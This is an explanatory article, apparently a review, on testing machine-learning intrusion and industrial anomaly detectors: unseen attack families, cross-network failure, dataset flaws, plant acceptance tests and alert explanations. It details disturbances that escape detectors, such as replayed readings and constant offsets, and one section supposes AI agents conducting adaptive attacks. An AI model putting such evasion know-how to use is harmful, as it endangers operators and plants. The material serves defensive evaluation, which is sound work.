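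| Detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All families in training** | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Denial of service left out | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service left out | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scans left out | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing left out | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
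| Botnet traffic left out | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks left out | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| **Mean of the six left-out families** | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

On unseen families, the best detector caught more than three times as many attack flows as the worst, although the first row shows little difference between the four. The means rise to 85.1%, 70.0%, 37.0% and 37.1% when weighted by the number of test flows, which gives more weight to the two large denial-of-service families.

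Results also varied widely with the random seed. The random forest caught between 80.8% and 85.1% of unseen port scans with two of the seeds, and between 22.9% and 25.9% with the other three. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The seeds changed only which flows were sampled and how training began, so two copies of the same product, trained in the same way, could differ this much on a new attack. If a vendor reports only one run, its detection rate may be unusually high.

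Zaro tested two anomaly detectors, to which every attack is equally new. An isolation forest gives a flow a high score if a few random cuts separate it from the rest of the data. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each flow, and a poor copy signals something unusual. At the same 1% false-positive rate, the isolation forest caught 10.5% of attack flows on average and the autoencoder 4.6%, both less than any of the supervised detectors. Normal traffic contains many odd but harmless flows, and an anomaly detector flags an attack only if it looks stranger than nearly all of them.

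Zaro also tried a simple method for unknown inputs. The model learns each known attack family separately and also flags a flow if its confidence that the flow is normal is low. Mean detection of left-out families rose from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost but fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for the random forest.

Most of this would not have been visible from the AUC alone. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but flagged only about 10% of them, because most of the scans scored higher than most normal flows but not higher than the top-scoring 1%. Averaged over the left-out families, XGBoost's AUC of 0.966 was slightly better than the random forest's 0.963, even though the random forest caught nearly twice as many attack flows.

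Even a 1% false-positive rate is nearly ninety times what the ten-person team in the earlier example could handle. That team would need a stricter threshold, which cannot raise any of the detection rates in the table and would probably lower many of them.

Zaro repeated the test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with three of the models and three seeds. Mean detection of left-out families was 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the 1D-CNN. XGBoost caught 4% of unseen password guessing on the first dataset but all of it on the second, so a family's name isn't enough to predict whether a detector will catch it. On the first dataset, Zaro also trained three of the models on the earlier part of each kind of traffic and tested them on the later part. Their detection of left-out families fell by another 3 to 8 percentage points, and they flagged 1.4% to 1.6% of normal flows instead of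 the intended 1%.

Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as substitutes for new ones, and added the left-out families only as a check. The check showed that the altered attacks were poor substitutes. The FT-Transformer still caught 94.6% of known attacks under the strongest alterations of realistic size, but only 22.8% of left-out families. XGBoost resisted alterations as well as the random forest did, but caught about half as much of the unseen traffic. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, likewise found no relation between a model's resistance to altered attacks and its ability to work on another network. A vendor's proof that attackers can't disguise known attacks is useful, but it isn't evidence of how well the system detects new ones.

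Zaro's paper is a preprint with a single author, who discloses that an AI assistant helped write and run the code. The code and the results for every seed are public. The test sets for web attacks and botnet traffic held only 32 and 221 flows per seed, and Zaro draws no conclusions about those two families. Larger neural networks trained for longer might do better. Both recordings come from test networks, and Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues note in *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection* that software imitating human users produced the normal traffic in both. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to a working network. The gap between known and left-out families is better supported, since it appeared for every model, with every seed and on both datasets.

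### Which unseen attacks detectors catch

In the same results, the random forest caught almost every flow of two unseen families on the first dataset and of four on the second. Zaro also cites a 2021 study by Sarhan and colleagues in which detectors caught most of the attack classes left out of training but failed on certain groups. An operator that chooses its model carefully can expect to catch some attacks that nobody has written a rule for.

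It is hard to predict which unseen attacks a detector will catch, though resemblance to a trained attack explains part of the pattern. All four models caught unseen distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood a target, plausibly because ordinary denial of service was still in training and produces similar traffic volumes. Kus and colleagues similarly found that industrial detectors caught few unknown attacks, and mostly those that overlapped with trained ones. But when distributed attacks were in training and ordinary denial of service was left out, the two neural networks missed about 96% of the unseen flows.

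Detection of a new attack also depends on how much it differs from normal traffic. In a leave-one-attack-out study, *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* found that detection failed on the attack family hardest to separate from harmless traffic, not the one least like the other attacks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a consistent result for quiet attacks. It tested models on CICIDS-2017 after training them without botnet and infiltration traffic. The infiltration flows imitated ordinary web sessions, and the infected machines rarely contacted their controllers. Every model missed all 159 attack flows, yet the weighted F1 score stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test traffic was harmless.

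Zaro's random forest, by contrast, caught 94% of unseen botnet flows from the same original recording. The two tests used different features and thresholds and left different attacks out of training. Both results rest on a few hundred flows at most. Infiltration had only two flows, and a detector that catches half of such traffic would miss both a quarter of the time. A detection rate for an unseen family therefore applies only to the model, features and threshold tested, and an operator should ask for all three along with the number of attacks tested.

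Researchers claim large gains from newer training methods. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to place normal flows close together and known attacks as far from them as possible. Each flow's score is its distance from the centre of the normal flows. The method is meant to use known attacks to help identify normal traffic, without learning that every attack must look like a known one. In their tests, unseen attacks fell between the two groups, far enough from normal traffic to be distinguished from it. The mean AUC for unseen attacks was 0.997, compared with 0.936 for the best of ten competing methods.

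However, Wilkie and colleagues left only two kinds of attack out of training: Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software, and SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form. Verkerken and colleagues counted just 11 Heartbleed flows and 21 SQL injection flows in the original recording. Two other kinds of web attack stayed in training, and an ordinary neural network already reached an AUC of 0.996 on SQL injection. The same network had an AUC of 0.07 on Heartbleed, ranking it below almost all normal traffic. The new method's AUC of 0.996 on Heartbleed is therefore a real improvement, though it is based on very few examples.

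Wilkie and colleagues also set no alert threshold, but they report that catching 95% of the unseen attacks would mean flagging about 0.5% of normal flows. That rate would be good in most of the tests above, but on the example network it comes to about 5,300 false alerts a day. A leave-one-family-out test with all web attacks removed from training, run at a false-positive rate an operator could handle, would show how much of the gain is real.

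### Moving a detector to another network

A leave-one-family-out test trains and tests a detector on the same network, but a vendor's customers all have different networks. Researchers have long known that this difference matters. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) cited earlier work in which near-perfect models did considerably worse on datasets they had not trained on.

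Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained models on each of two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, and tested them on both. A random forest trained on UNSW-NB15 had an accuracy of 95.1% on that dataset and 38.1% on TON_IoT. When trained on TON_IoT, it had an accuracy of 99.8% on that dataset and 39.5% on UNSW-NB15. The published precision and recall imply that, on the dataset it wasn't trained on, the model flagged a larger share of harmless records than of attacks. It flagged 38% of attacks and about 62% of harmless records when moved from UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT, and 53% of attacks and about 84% of harmless records in the other direction.

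Only logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features, seemed to work on a different dataset. It reached 77.8% accuracy on TON_IoT after training on UNSW-NB15, but the same calculation shows that it flagged nearly every record as an attack. About 78% of the test records were attacks, so a program that always raised an alert would have been just as accurate.

Part of the decline may be due to the models having less information in the cross-network tests than in tests on their own datasets, because the two datasets describe traffic differently and share only seven features. Testing the models on their own datasets with only those seven features would separate the effect of losing features from the effect of changing networks.

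The decline also appears between much more similar datasets. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* trained a random forest to tell floods from normal traffic on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then tested it on two recordings of floods from the same institute, using 45 shared features. It performed slightly worse than chance on both. Adjusting its scores using the first 10% of the new traffic, with correct labels, made its probabilities much more accurate in both cases. Its ability to tell attacks from normal traffic recovered well on one recording but only weakly on the other. An operator who checked only the probabilities would have missed this difference.

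Anomaly detectors have the same difficulty. Verkerken and colleagues tested four of them on CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, whose normal traffic came from the same simulated users. The main difference between the datasets was the network, which grew from 14 machines in a laboratory to 500 in a commercial cloud. The detectors were on average 25.63% less accurate on the unfamiliar dataset than in a conventional test.

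Hakim and colleagues took four small models meant for industrial sensors and controllers, trained them on one dataset and tested them on two others. Strong results on the first network did not carry over to the new ones. Which of the two new networks looked harder depended on whether the test data contained equal numbers of attacks and harmless records or a realistic share of attacks. A little retraining on labelled traffic from the new network helped some models much more than others. One of the two test datasets lacked four of the sixteen features, which they filled with zeros, so the results on that dataset partly reflect missing data.

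None of these studies tested a commercial product on a customer's network, and vendors may train on far more varied traffic than the studies did. Still, buyers have no reason to assume that a score measured on another network applies to their own network. A trial on their own recorded traffic, with a few staged attacks added, would at least reveal a detector that flags 62% of harmless records.

### Faults in the datasets

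Models sometimes fail on a second network because they learned patterns in the first dataset that had little to do with attacks. Hakim and colleagues cite Engelen and colleagues, who showed that models could reach high accuracy on a popular benchmark from the destination port alone. An attack tool in a laboratory often aims at one fixed port, so a model can infer the label from the port number. Hakim and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing port numbers with four broad categories, but the models then relied on the categories. The most influential category was 96 times as common in the training network's attack traffic as in one target network's, and 435 times as common as in the other's.

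Addresses and times can reveal which traffic is an attack in the same way. If every attack in a recording comes from two machines, a model can learn their addresses, and if each attack runs on its own day, the model can identify it by date. Zaro therefore removed addresses, ports and timestamps before training.

Duplicate flows are a simpler fault. Zaro found 384,746 exact copies among 2.1 million flows in the corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, or about 18%. In a random split with 70% of the data in training, a test flow with one exact copy has a 70% chance of having that copy in the training set, so the model can classify it by memorizing the copy. Removing exact copies doesn't fully solve the problem, because flows from one attack session can be almost identical. Zaro therefore treats the near-perfect scores on known attacks as an upper limit on performance in use, not an estimate of it.

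Labels can be wrong too. Engelen and colleagues documented systematic errors in how CIC-IDS2017 grouped packets into flows and labelled those flows, and Zaro cites later work by Lanvin and colleagues showing that such errors substantially change reported detection rates. Some labels are a matter of judgement. Zaro followed the advice of the researchers who corrected the data and counted attack attempts that had no effect as harmless, but an operator might want an alert about them.

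Testing can introduce other faults. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), by Arp and colleagues, catalogues practices that inflate results, including data snooping, in which information from the test data enters training. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review, also identifies leakage from later traffic into earlier training data and a lack of variety among datasets. Small mistakes in handling data can do as much damage. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, reading the dates with the month first turns ten days of recording into two, which ruins any split by time.

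*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* includes an easy check for some of these errors. The tester shuffles the training labels and trains the model again. Its score should fall to the level of guessing, and in that study it fell to 0.065 with fifteen kinds of traffic. A higher score would mean that the correct answers were reaching the model by some other route. The check cannot reveal duplicates or telltale port numbers, because shuffling the labels destroys those shortcuts too. To find those, a buyer has to ask how many duplicates the tester removed and which features the model relies on most.

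### AI as a source of new attacks

AI systems can now find software flaws. Jibunoh and colleagues cite Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that has reportedly identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other common software. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old, and another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16. If attackers obtain similar tools, operators will face more break-ins through flaws that no signature covers. Detectors that recognise what intruders do after breaking in would become more valuable, as long as intruders keep behaving in familiar ways.

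Attack traffic may not stay familiar if AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own, conduct the attacks. A human intruder often runs a ready-made scanning tool, which leaves the same pattern each time. An agent could choose each connection based on what it had just found, work on many machines at once and rewrite its tools for every target. To a detector, this traffic might look like a slow variant of a known scan or like a new family of attack. The recordings used in most of the tests above cannot show which, because they date from 2017 and 2018, before such agents existed. An operator can include an AI-driven attacker in its next live exercise, record the traffic, and ask the vendor to test the detector on that recording before adding any of it to the training data.

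## Testing industrial detectors on a real plant

Many detectors in industrial plants monitor temperatures, pressures, flows and valve positions, because network records can't show whether a tank is about to overflow. These measurements follow regular patterns and are physically linked, which should make them well suited to anomaly detection. But most of the evidence comes from simulators and purpose-built testbeds, and detectors have done worse in the few comparisons that include a real plant.

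### From sensor readings to an alarm

Suppose a water tank has a floor area of 2 m². If 6 m³ of water flows in each hour and 4 m³ flows out, the level rises by one metre an hour. If an attacker freezes the level reading while the tank fills, the reported level no longer matches the flows, even if each reading looks ordinary on its own. Blakely (2026), in *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, lists ten constraints for a cold trap, the part of a liquid-sodium loop that purifies the sodium. For example, its temperatures must stay between 100 and 300 °C, and its sensors must agree to within 5 °C.

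Engineers can write such rules by hand, but a learned detector estimates them from a recording of normal operation. It may forecast the expected reading from earlier ones or take it from an autoencoder's reconstruction of the actual reading. The residual is the actual reading minus the expected one.

Residuals are rarely zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. The detector therefore has to judge whether a residual is large by the standards of normal operation. Shi and colleagues do this with a score that they call an energy:

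*e* = ½ (*r* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*r* − *μ*)

Here *r* is the list of residuals at one moment, *μ* is their average in normal operation, and *Σ* is their covariance matrix, which records how much each residual varies and which ones vary together. Suppose two neighbouring thermometers have residuals with a standard deviation of 1 °C and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually err in the same direction. If both read 2 °C too high, *e* is about 2. If one reads 2 °C too high and the other 2 °C too low, *e* is 40, because the errors are just as large but no longer follow the usual pattern.

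The last step is a threshold, such as the score that only 0.1% of normal samples exceed.

### An early warning from a gas pipeline

Researchers had reported detection rates above 99% for industrial detectors whose training data included attacks. In 2022, Kus and colleagues tested three such detectors on attacks they had not trained on. The detectors were a random forest, a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network, which reads data as a sequence. The test data came from a small gas pipeline system with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. The data contained 274,628 network packets, about 22% of them from attacks, and covered 35 attack types in seven categories.

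The first experiment left one attack type or one whole category out of the training data at a time, similar to the leave-one-family-out test for networks. Detection rates for some attack types dropped to between 3.2% and 14.7%. When the whole category of malicious parameter commands, such as false setpoints, was left out, the random forest's detection rate for that category fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. Precision hardly changed, so reporting only precision would have hidden the failure.

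In a second experiment, Kus and colleagues reversed the first by training each detector on normal traffic and a single attack type or category, then measuring which other attacks it caught. The results showed why the detectors had caught some unseen attacks in the first experiment. For example, two categories both used command codes that never occur in normal operation, and a random forest trained on either category recognised the other. The researchers concluded that the detectors had mostly learned signatures of their training attacks, not how the pipeline normally behaves.

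One group of attacks sent false pressure readings. Two of them sent absurd values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and a third sent mostly normal values, such as 7.52. Training the random forest on the plausible values helped it detect the absurd ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A vendor's demonstration with absurd readings is therefore weak evidence that its detector can catch an attacker who sends plausible ones.

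The study covers only three detectors and one small system. Kus and colleagues wanted to include more detectors and wrote to the researchers behind four other publications, but received only one reply, a refusal. They then rebuilt those detectors but could not reproduce the published results. They also didn't test detectors trained only on normal data, the kind the next study used.

### The same disturbances on a simulator and a real plant

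In an October 2026 preprint, Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, compared 11 anomaly detectors on two processes. One was the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, with 53 channels of sensor readings and commands. The other was a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, with 143 channels.

The detectors belonged to four families:

- **Classical methods** included principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a few patterns that explain most of the variation across all sensors and flags readings that these patterns can't rebuild. The others were Hotelling's *T*², which measures distance from the normal average, an isolation forest and a change-point detector, which looks for sudden changes.
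- **Neural methods** were an autoencoder and a forecasting network.
- **Dependency methods** learned statistical relations between sensors.
- **Causal methods** tried to learn which sensors influence which others.

Blakely took nine disturbances from an analysis of how control of the sodium loop could become unsafe. Each was a defined change, such as adding an oscillation to a flow reading, that software could apply to either process. The simulator lacked the equipment for two of them, so the comparison between processes covers seven. Earlier comparisons had mostly used each plant's own faults, which made it impossible to separate the effect of the plant from that of the fault.

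The size of each disturbance depended on the channel. If the channel's allowed range starts at *ℓ* and has width *S*, the software set the size with

*x* = *ℓ* + *S* × *b*

where *b* is a random number between 0 and 1. Four severity levels used different distributions for *b*. At level 1, *b* varied as much as the channel does in normal operation. At level 2 it had a standard deviation of one-sixth, whatever the channel. For one simulator channel, whose readings normally had a standard deviation of about 5% of the range, that meant more than three times the usual spread. Level 3 pushed values towards the limits, and level 4 could pass them. Blakely reports mainly on level 2, where readings often move far from normal but stay inside the range, so a simple limit alarm doesn't react.

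The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each family flagged at severity level 2. The false-positive rate was 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day.

| Disturbance | Plant, classical | Plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several thermometers moved together | 100% | 12% | not possible | not possible |
| Sensors pinned to an abnormal value | 100% | 10% | not possible | not possible |
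| Small setpoint changes that imitate an operator | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Related sensors shifted together | 100% | 2% | 100% | 41% |
| Lower sensor precision and added noise | 100% | 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Slow drift with gaps in the data | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Oscillation in flow readings | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

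On the plant, the best classical methods flagged every disturbed sample in seven of the nine cases, while no neural method flagged more than 12% in any case. The neural methods had looked useful against several disturbances on the simulator. An operator might have chosen one because it flagged 90% of disturbed samples on the unstable control loop, but the same detector flagged only 1% on the sodium loop.

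The two dependency methods, which rely on relations between sensors, flagged 2% or less in eight of the nine plant cases. This is surprising if such relations are supposed to be a major advantage of industrial data, but one method monitored at most 25 of the 143 channels and the other fewer than 100 sensor pairs. PCA and Hotelling's *T*² also use correlations between sensors, so the result doesn't show that these relations are useless.

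Simulator results predicted the detectors' relative performance somewhat better than their detection rates. At the 0.1% false-positive rate, about 22% of detector pairs switched order between the simulated and real processes. Blakely claims only a positive association, because its statistical significance depended on how the results were combined. An operator can use a simulator to shortlist detectors, but not to estimate their detection rates on site.

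### Disturbances that a detector cannot register

The change-point detector adds up three quantities for each channel: the difference between consecutive readings, the change in that difference, and the recent variance. Suppose an attacker adds a constant *c* to every reading. The difference between two consecutive readings is then

(*x*ₜ + *c*) − (*x*ₜ₋₁ + *c*) = *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁

The change-point detector had an AUC of 0.500 on the plant, no better than guessing, at all four severity levels of the disturbance that shifts related sensors together. Adding a constant to every reading changes neither the variance of the readings nor the differences between consecutive ones. For example, temperatures of 250.1, 250.3 and 250.2 °C give the same differences after someone adds 8 °C to each. Only the first shifted reading stands out from the one before it. A lower threshold would not help, because the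 score does not reflect the shift.

The change-point detector ranked frozen sensors as slightly less suspicious than healthy ones, because real sensors always fluctuate a little and frozen ones don't. PCA, which compares levels, had an AUC of 1.000 on the same disturbance. The change-point detector had an AUC of 1.000 on four other disturbances, so it would still be worth having alongside PCA.

An average score hides such gaps. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) compared four methods on data from an Argonne sodium facility, and change-point detection had the highest mean AUC, 0.785. A buyer who relied on that average might have installed only that method and had no protection against a constant offset.

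No method detected replayed readings on either process. In a replay, the attacker records genuine readings and later sends them in place of the live ones, so the values are normal. Li, in *Passive Methods for Detection of Subtle Process Variations*, counts replays among the most realistic threats because they are simple to carry out and can get past conventional anomaly detection. To catch one, a plant needs evidence other than the replayed readings, such as a gauge on a separate line or network records that show a new sender.

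### How far the plant results reach

Blakely added the disturbances to recorded data. In their earlier study, Blakely and colleagues said they worked on copies because this gave them much more freedom than attacking a real molten-sodium facility, and because they knew what normal readings looked like for the same period. The drawback is that the plant cannot react. If an attacker changed a valve command in a running plant, the controller would compensate and other readings would change, which could make the attack easier or harder to detect.

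The test period also lay inside the training period, so each model had already trained on the undisturbed version of the hours it was tested on, and the thresholds came from the same data. The study therefore measures whether a disturbance stands out from operation the model was trained on, and the false-positive rate could be higher in later months. Blakely did not measure this effect, which may differ between model families because flexible models such as neural networks fit their training data more closely than simple ones.

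The detection rates measure the share of samples flagged, not the share of disturbances detected. A detector that scores every sample and flags 12% of the 120 in a one-hour disturbance still raises about 14 alerts, so the neural methods may have been more useful than the table suggests. Listing only the best detector in each family also favours the classical family, because it had four detectors and the neural family had two. Any one classical detector may not have caught all seven disturbances.

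Blakely divided the plant's record into 2,796 stretches, of which 96.4% were steady operation and none was a start-up or shutdown. Simple methods do well when a process stays close to one operating point. Blakely expects more flexible models to do better at a plant that often changes its mode of operation, but couldn't test this in the study. The study also included no simulated attackers that adapted to the detector.

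The study also does not explain why detection was worse on the real plant than in the simulation. The two processes differ in many ways besides one being simulated, and those differences might make the sodium loop a harder case. Testing this would require results from other plants.

### Other plants and public testbeds

*Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) used the same chemical simulator. In a 2026 follow-up, Hartung and other colleagues benchmarked 30 methods, 26 of them deep neural networks, on the simulator and two continuously operated pilot plants. According to Blakely, average scores on the real data were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best.

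That benchmark used ordinary process faults, not attacks, and measured F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Blakely's study tests fewer methods on fewer plants, but it includes attacks and measures detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. Since the two studies agree despite using different equipment, disturbances and measures, the drop is less likely to be peculiar to one sodium loop.

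Public testbeds lie between a simulator and a working plant. SWaT, the best known, is a small but real water treatment plant with six stages. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes the SWaT dataset as having 51 sensors and actuators and 36 attacks, which engineers designed by hand and carried out over four days. The plant could respond to these attacks, which it cannot do when disturbances are added to a recording. Designing the attacks was slow, and some did not have the intended effect, or any effect.

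A detector's high score on one testbed may depend on the kind of attack that testbed contains. In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) compared SWaT with WADI, a water distribution testbed, and HAI, which combines industrial equipment with a simulation. They measured drift, spikes, oscillation, repetition and switching in short windows of data. In HAI, jumps between consecutive readings were typically larger during attacks than in normal operation. In SWaT, the median jump was 0.032 standard deviations during attacks and 0.216 in normal operation, because many attacks froze readings.

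A detector that looks for sudden changes would probably do well on HAI and badly on SWaT for this reason alone. Kampourakis and colleagues caution that their measures describe the shape of the readings, not how dangerous an attack is. Operators can still use the five measures to check whether a vendor's benchmark includes the kinds of disturbance that worry their own engineers.

### Locating the stage that failed

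A detector can miss a disturbance in a trial because its model of normal operation is out of date, because the disturbance barely affects the residuals, or because the threshold is wrong. A vendor that retrains the model after every miss may therefore be fixing the wrong problem. In August 2026, Shi and colleagues published a procedure for telling these causes apart and tried it with five detectors on each of SWaT, WADI and HAI.

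The first check is whether the stored average and covariance of normal residuals, the reference, still fit. The tester computes the energy *e* for every moment of the new recording, takes the median for each hour, and then takes the median of those hourly values. With *p* residuals, the expected energy in normal operation is *p*/2, so

*D* = median of the hourly medians / (*p*/2)

With 50 residuals, *p*/2 is 25. If the typical hour has a median energy of 30, *D* is 30/25, or 1.2, and the reference can stay. A median of 500 gives a *D* of 20, and the reference may need updating. Shi and colleagues kept the reference when *D* was below 3, considered updating it when *D* was above 10, and made no recommendation for values in between. The check needs no attack labels, but a long attack can also raise *D*.

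*D* indicated keeping the reference in eight of the 15 combinations, and updating would have made the ranking of attacks worse in all eight. Updating helped in four of the other seven. It raised one detector's AUC on WADI from 0.450 to 0.785 without any change to the detector's model. Updating only where *D* indicated it gave a mean AUC of 0.809, compared with 0.751 for never updating and 0.759 for always updating. Automatic updates can be harmful because attack data may enter the reference.

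The next check is whether attack moments have higher energies than normal ones once the reference fits. One detector on SWaT had an AUC below 0.43 under every reference. In such a case, a new threshold can't help much, so the operator should consider a different score, a different model or additional sensors.

If a detector ranks readings well but raises poor alarms, the tester keeps the residuals the same and changes only the threshold. A threshold that followed recent scores largely fixed one detector on SWaT but not another. The second did better with a reference update, flagging 1.3% of normal readings instead of 10.4% and catching 35.1% of attack readings instead of 16.4%.

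A more accurate model of the process doesn't always detect attacks better. On HAI, Shi and colleagues reduced one model's prediction error on normal data by 27.3%. Its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate then rose from 67.1% to 72.1% with the old reference, but fell to 50.4% when they refitted the reference. So a vendor with a more accurate prediction model still has to repeat the attack tests.

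The procedure works only on a finished recording, and its limits of 3 and 10 don't suit every process. In a trial on short batch processes, only 5 of the 17 recordings marked for an update improved. An operator would have to set its own limits, and could do so during the acceptance test.

### An acceptance test for a site

A site can build its test from the same parts, starting with the hazard analysis that many plants already have. Such an analysis lists harmful outcomes and the control actions that could cause them. For each one, engineers ask which false reading or command would bring it about, then write this down as a disturbance with particular channels, a size and a duration. An invented list for a waterworks might look like this:

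| Harmful outcome | Disturbance added to the recording | Latest useful alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tank overflows | Level reading frozen while the inflow continues | 20 minutes |
| Too much chlorine in the water | Dosing setpoint raised in small steps within its normal range | 10 minutes |
| Pump runs dry | Flow readings replayed from the previous day | 2 minutes |
| Filter membrane damaged | Constant amount subtracted from a pressure reading | 1 hour |

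The physical process determines the values in the last column. If the tank overflows after 30 minutes and staff need 10 minutes to close the valve by hand, the alarm must come within 20 minutes for them to prevent the overflow.

The recording should come from the site itself and include start-ups, shutdowns, maintenance and, if possible, more than one season. The tester trains the detector on the earliest part, sets the threshold on a later part, and measures false alarms and detection on the last part. This avoids the overlap in Blakely's study. The tester should count false alarms separately for each mode of operation, because a detector that raises few in steady operation may raise dozens during a single start-up.

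The tester then adds each disturbance to copies of the last part at many different times. If the detector raises a timely alarm in 50 out of 50 well-separated trials, its true detection rate for that disturbance is at least about 94% with 95% confidence, because 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. This bound applies only to disturbances of the same kind and size under similar conditions. Neural detectors also need to be tested over several training runs, because the autoencoder's results in Blakely's study varied noticeably with the random seed.

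The same test should include two inexpensive baselines, the plant's existing limit alarms and a statistical method such as PCA or Hotelling's *T*². In Blakely's study, a limit alarm raised no false alarms but caught almost nothing until disturbances became severe. PCA is harder to beat. Blakely cites work by Kravchik and Shabtai in which PCA, given suitably prepared data, caught a large share of attacks on three public industrial datasets. If the AI detector catches nothing that PCA misses at the same number of false alarms, the operator has little reason to pay for it.

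The final choice may be a combination of detectors. One that compares levels and one that measures change can each catch attacks the other misses, provided that their combined alerts stay within the alert budget. The waterworks above would still need another way to detect the replayed flow readings, such as a separate measurement of the pump's power use, which drops when the pump runs dry.

Disturbances added to a recording can't show how the controllers or the staff would respond. Engineers can try a few disturbances on a test rig or a simulator with the controllers running. They can also stage one or two harmless ones on the plant, with process engineers present and the safety system active. If the alarms come much later on the plant than in the recording, the operator should rely on the plant results.

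## What an alert explanation must show, and how to test it

Even when an alert arrives in time, staff must decide whether to dismiss it, investigate it or act on it at once, and each choice requires different information. To dismiss the 2:10 a.m. alert about the laptop, an analyst needs evidence of a harmless cause, such as an inventory job scheduled for that hour. To investigate it, the analyst needs to know where to look next. Before disconnecting the laptop or switching a plant's pump to manual control, staff need to know that they have the right device and what else will stop working.

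Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24. The interviewees wanted the suspicious address or file, a recommended next step, and facts about their own organisation, such as the importance of the affected machine. They rarely mentioned charts of how much each feature contributed to a score. The paper also cites Mink and colleagues, who found that machine-learning tools often lack explanations with enough context to act on.

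### One alert explained in five ways

The laptop's alert scored 0.93, above the threshold of 0.90. These invented explanations show what an analyst might get besides the score.

| Explanation | What the analyst sees | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched rule with its evidence | Rule: more than 100 destinations in a minute. Found: 400, with a list of addresses | Whether an inventory tool made the connections |
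| Feature attribution | Number of destinations +0.615, hour of the day +0.215 | Whether the activity was harmful |
| Error per feature | Destinations: expected 0, recorded 400. Data received: expected 0 MB, recorded 0.2 MB | Which departure caused the other |
| Counterfactual | No alert if the laptop had contacted fewer than 320 machines | Why it contacted so many |
| Graph of linked events | Unknown program starts at 2:07 → 400 connections at 2:10 → sign-in to a file server at 2:12 | Which link raised the score, unless the graph marks it |

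A matched rule is the easiest explanation to check because the analyst can compare it with the records. In the earlier case of the furniture whose name included "drop table", an analyst who saw only the matched words could have closed the alert in seconds.

Attribution methods estimate how much each feature influenced a score. LIME varies the input slightly, records how the score changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. LEMNA does something similar with a more flexible model designed for security data. A saliency map uses the detector's internal calculations to find the inputs the score is most sensitive to. Rastogi and colleagues illustrate eight such methods on one log line, a failed login by a user called "admin". All eight highlight some combination of the failed login, the user name and the address, which an analyst could already read in the line.

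An anomaly detector that predicts readings already computes an error for each feature, so reporting those errors takes almost no extra computation. In a plant, each feature is a sensor or an actuator (a device such as a valve or pump), so the list of errors is also a list of places to inspect.

Alerts from graph-based detectors take more work to explain. Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, added explanations to KAIROS, a detector that links programs, files and network connections in a graph and flags events it predicts badly. They tested the explanations on a recorded attack from 2018. The explanation identified a web server starting a command shell, the shell's use of a file, and its connection to an outside address. Each event took about three to five seconds to explain, except one that took about 30 seconds when the program had to switch to a slower processor.

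### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, divides a score among the features with a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Let *v*(*S*) be the average score when the features in the set *S* keep their actual values and all others take values from a background sample, such as a week of ordinary records. With *n* features in the set *F*, the share of feature *i* is

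*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features in *F* that excludes feature *i*. The last bracket is the change in score when feature *i* joins the set. The fraction in front gives equal weight to every order in which the features could join.

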